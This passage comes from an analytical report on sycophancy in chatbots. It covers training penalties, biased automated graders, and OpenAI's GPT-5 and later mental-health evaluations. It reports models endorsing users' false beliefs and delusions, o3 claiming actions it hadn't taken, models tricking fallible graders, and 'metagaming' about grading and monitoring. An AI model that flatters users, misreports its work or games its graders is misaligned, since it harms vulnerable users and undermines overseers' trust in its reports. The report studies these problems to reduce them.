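Here β is the strength of optimisation, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's endorsing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. If the reward already favours correction by this measure, the penalty λ* is zero and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise λ* cancels the advantage of agreement, and the trained model agrees as often as it did at the start. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet this condition, theirs is closest to the one uncorrected training would have produced, so a developer should lose as little as possible of anything else the training taught.

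The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what is already there. In the earlier invented example, with weights of 0.4 on the primary reward and 0.6 on clicks, agreement had an advantage of 0.2, so λ* is 0.2. The table shows the results of that penalty and larger ones, again with β at 2.

| Penalty on endorsing a false belief | Agreement after training, starting from 30% | Agreement after training, starting from 60% |
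|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 69% |
| 0.2 (the minimal correction) | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |

A model that learned to agree 60% of the time through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning still does so after the minimal correction, but a penalty of 2 lowers the rate to 4%. Each penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor, $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, whether the model learned the habit from Reddit, example answers or an earlier round of clicks. A developer can therefore correct a trait at a different stage from the one where it arose.

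Shapira and colleagues similarly write that reducing sycophancy is relatively straightforward with a reliable detector of agreement, because the developer can simply penalise it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from a reward and got less sycophantic answers. That experiment used the reward to select the best of several answers, which is weaker evidence than a full training run.

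Building the detector is hard because people often imply a belief instead of stating it, and a model can support a belief through selective framing without agreeing outright. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and training against it encourages the model to exploit them. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, or the model will learn to contradict people who are right. A grader can check that 18 − 12 is not 5, but it can't look up whether a user's sister is jealous of her, so it can't always tell when the user is wrong.

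Open models provide some evidence that later training can reduce what earlier training taught. Preference training made OLMo 3 less willing to accept the framing of users who were in the wrong, though it also made the model more validating. GPT-5's score seems to be the stronger kind of penalty, since OpenAI describes no limit that would keep it from pushing sycophancy below the starting level. If imitation caused much of the sycophancy that remained in GPT-4o after the rollback, falls of 69% and 75% suggest that OpenAI's new training removed a good part of it. Alternatively, GPT-5 may have learned less sycophancy from its training text to begin with. A rollback couldn't have made either improvement.

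A penalty can suppress sycophancy without removing it, though. In the example, some agreement remains even under the largest penalty, and real training covers only some of the situations a user might bring up. A model may stop praising bad business plans because its training conversations included plenty of them, yet still agree with a kind of claim that was missing from those conversations.

### When the grader has its own bias

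Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by other models. But an automated grader can favour agreement too. This can happen when its criteria stress values such as supportiveness and empathy, as they did in an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

The team picked 20 such values from 3,602 that chatbots express in real conversations. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then wrote grading criteria for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some criteria encouraged it. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

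For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with criteria that emphasised it and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the copies trained towards the opposites 36.93%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still widening when training stopped. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

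A model trained with a neutral grader agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time. Emphasising the values raised that rate by about two percentage points, and favouring their opposites lowered it by about one. The effect is small, the model was small, and the values were chosen to produce the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against using it to estimate how much accidental sycophancy graders cause in real products. Still, a company that wants a warm chatbot would naturally ask for supportiveness and empathy.

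The experiment also shows that changing the grader may do little if the change isn't aimed at the problem. Even when graders favoured the opposite of supportiveness or empathy, the model still endorsed more than a third of the claims it should have challenged.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning may also teach models to be overconfident, cheat or trick a fallible grader, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions that it hadn't. When training GPT-5's reasoning model, OpenAI therefore included tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it. On a coding test, 17% of the new model's responses were deceptive, compared with 47% for o3. On questions about images that OpenAI had removed, the figures were 9% and 87%.

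A sycophancy reward carries a similar risk, because a model could stop flattering users while getting better at producing whatever the grader scores highly. Users benefit as long as the grader recognises sycophancy, but the reward doesn't encourage honesty in cases the grader misses. Adler worries that instructions may teach a model to avoid only obvious flattery, and the same concern applies to rewards. OpenAI's card doesn't report whether the sycophancy reward had this effect on GPT-5.

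OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measuring a related habit called "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The measurement covers only the model's written reasoning, so it can't detect a model that has learned to please graders without writing about it.

### The October 2025 update

Training with the sycophancy score did not make GPT-5 reliable with people in distress. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the default version with one trained specifically for such conversations, and published the results three weeks later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's answers. OpenAI used detailed guides to good and bad behaviour to train and grade the model.

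| Topic | August GPT-5, automated grading | October GPT-5, automated grading | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable | 52% |

OpenAI estimated that, in live traffic, responses falling short of its standards had become 65% less common for mental health and for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance.

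OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, so the 27% score suggests that a general penalty didn't teach the model to handle a user with a delusion. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The low score partly reflects that choice, and nearly any different model would have done better on those cases.

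The clinicians also found less improvement than the automated grader did. On mental health, the grader counted 89% fewer unacceptable responses from the October version of GPT-5 than from the August version. The clinicians found only 39% fewer from the October version than from GPT-4o, an older model that was presumably no better than the August one. The two comparisons used different conversations, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, which would obscure a real difference between models. Even so, the automated scores probably make the October version look safer than the clinicians judged it to be.

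In the best-known figure from this update, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. It gave that figure only for suicide and self-harm, for which the accompanying chart covers requests for instructions, and did not say how many turns the conversations had. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 would keep resisting a false belief for as long as Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT.

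In the system card for GPT-5.1, the next version, OpenAI describes its offline tests as typically very long conversations in which past models behaved badly in earlier turns. OpenAI used these tests to compare GPT-5.1 with the August and October versions of GPT-5, so the improvement from 27% to 92% was probably measured largely on such conversations. If so, the result is encouraging, because new training made GPT-5 much better at breaking with earlier bad replies, which is what someone returning to an old chat with GPT-4o would have needed.

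These tests start from conversations that have already gone wrong, so they can't show whether the new model would go wrong on its own over a long conversation. OpenAI later found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on mental health than the October version, though still better than the August one.

Outside assessments from the same month were similarly mixed. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice for specific conditions instead of just recommending a crisis hotline. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns over longer conversations. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations. It is unclear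 whether Vasan's team tested GPT-5 before or after the update.

The MIT lab that had earlier studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 was much better at handling simulated mental health crises. The model still did less well when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users found GPT-5, the safer model, colder and felt they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but soon brought the old model back as an option for paying users.

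Users who switched back to GPT-4o did not benefit from GPT-5's better scores. They probably included many of the people most attached to GPT-4o, so average figures for the default model may have excluded some of the people at greatest risk.

OpenAI announced that its router, a program that chooses which model answers, would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user had picked another one. By late September, OpenAI was testing this. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

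A router that sends sensitive messages to GPT-5 can interrupt a spiral without any retraining of GPT-4o. A sensible reply from GPT-5 stays in the conversation and may also influence what GPT-4o writes next, but GPT-4o's earlier replies stay too. The router also has to detect that a message is sensitive, which may be difficult when an excited question about a new mathematical formula doesn't look like distress.

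OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. This ended any sycophancy specific to that model for ChatGPT users, which no earlier fix had fully done.

The complaints also created pressure to change the replacement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let users choose friendlier personalities. Even without a click-based reward, a company that wants more daily users can easily choose a warmer model or prompt, and user approval then shapes ChatGPT through that choice.

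### Long conversations in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's tests have since become better suited to finding drift. With GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026, OpenAI introduced simulated users whose messages depend on the model's replies. The new tests check every reply, whereas earlier ones used fixed conversations and graded only the last reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies from four reasoning models that complied with OpenAI's safety policies.

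| Topic | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 93.7% |

Most of the improvement came with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, where violations rose from 2.3% to 6.3% of replies. OpenAI deliberately makes the test conversations difficult, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, improved on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three categories.

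OpenAI doesn't state the number of turns in these tests for either GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the percentages are hard to interpret. If 98.1% of replies are safe and failures are independent, 17% of ten-reply conversations contain at least one bad reply, and 62% of fifty-reply conversations do. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would lower both figures. An average also doesn't show whether the bad replies come early or late. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that conversations with nearly the same overall level of a behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. To show drift, OpenAI would have to publish the failure rate at different points in the conversation, such as turns 5, 50 and 200.

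The new tests also measure something narrower than sycophancy. The GPT-5 card had a section on sycophancy, but the contents list of the GPT-5.5 card doesn't include one. The mental health category covers delusions, where validation does the most harm, but a model could praise every bad business plan without violating a safety policy. So no published series of scores shows whether the low sycophancy of August 2025 has lasted. Independent tests provide a little of the missing evidence. In the 25-turn test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra eventually endorsed a stereotype in a fifth of conversations.

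OpenAI has also changed the information ChatGPT receives. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can consult them in later chats when there is a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. These notes are meant to make the model more careful, whereas ordinary memory can make a model more agreeable by recording what the user believes. In OpenAI's tests, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

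OpenAI reported that its May 2026 updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It didn't give the underlying rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, for example, or from 60% to 90%.

The evidence that these changes reduce drift in long conversations is therefore weaker than the evidence on inherited agreement. A reward signal can reduce drift only if training includes long conversations and the grader reads enough of each one. A grader that sees a single reply may approve every reply in a conversation that is slowly drifting, because each goes only slightly further than the last. The sycophancy score for GPT-5 used conversations representative of real traffic. If most were short, the model got little practice at disagreeing late in a chat. The October update and the simulated users come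 closer to meeting these conditions, and the results suggest progress with suicidal users and with conversations that have already gone wrong.

Less information is available about delusions that develop slowly. The safety summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so a delusion like Brooks's would not trigger one by itself.
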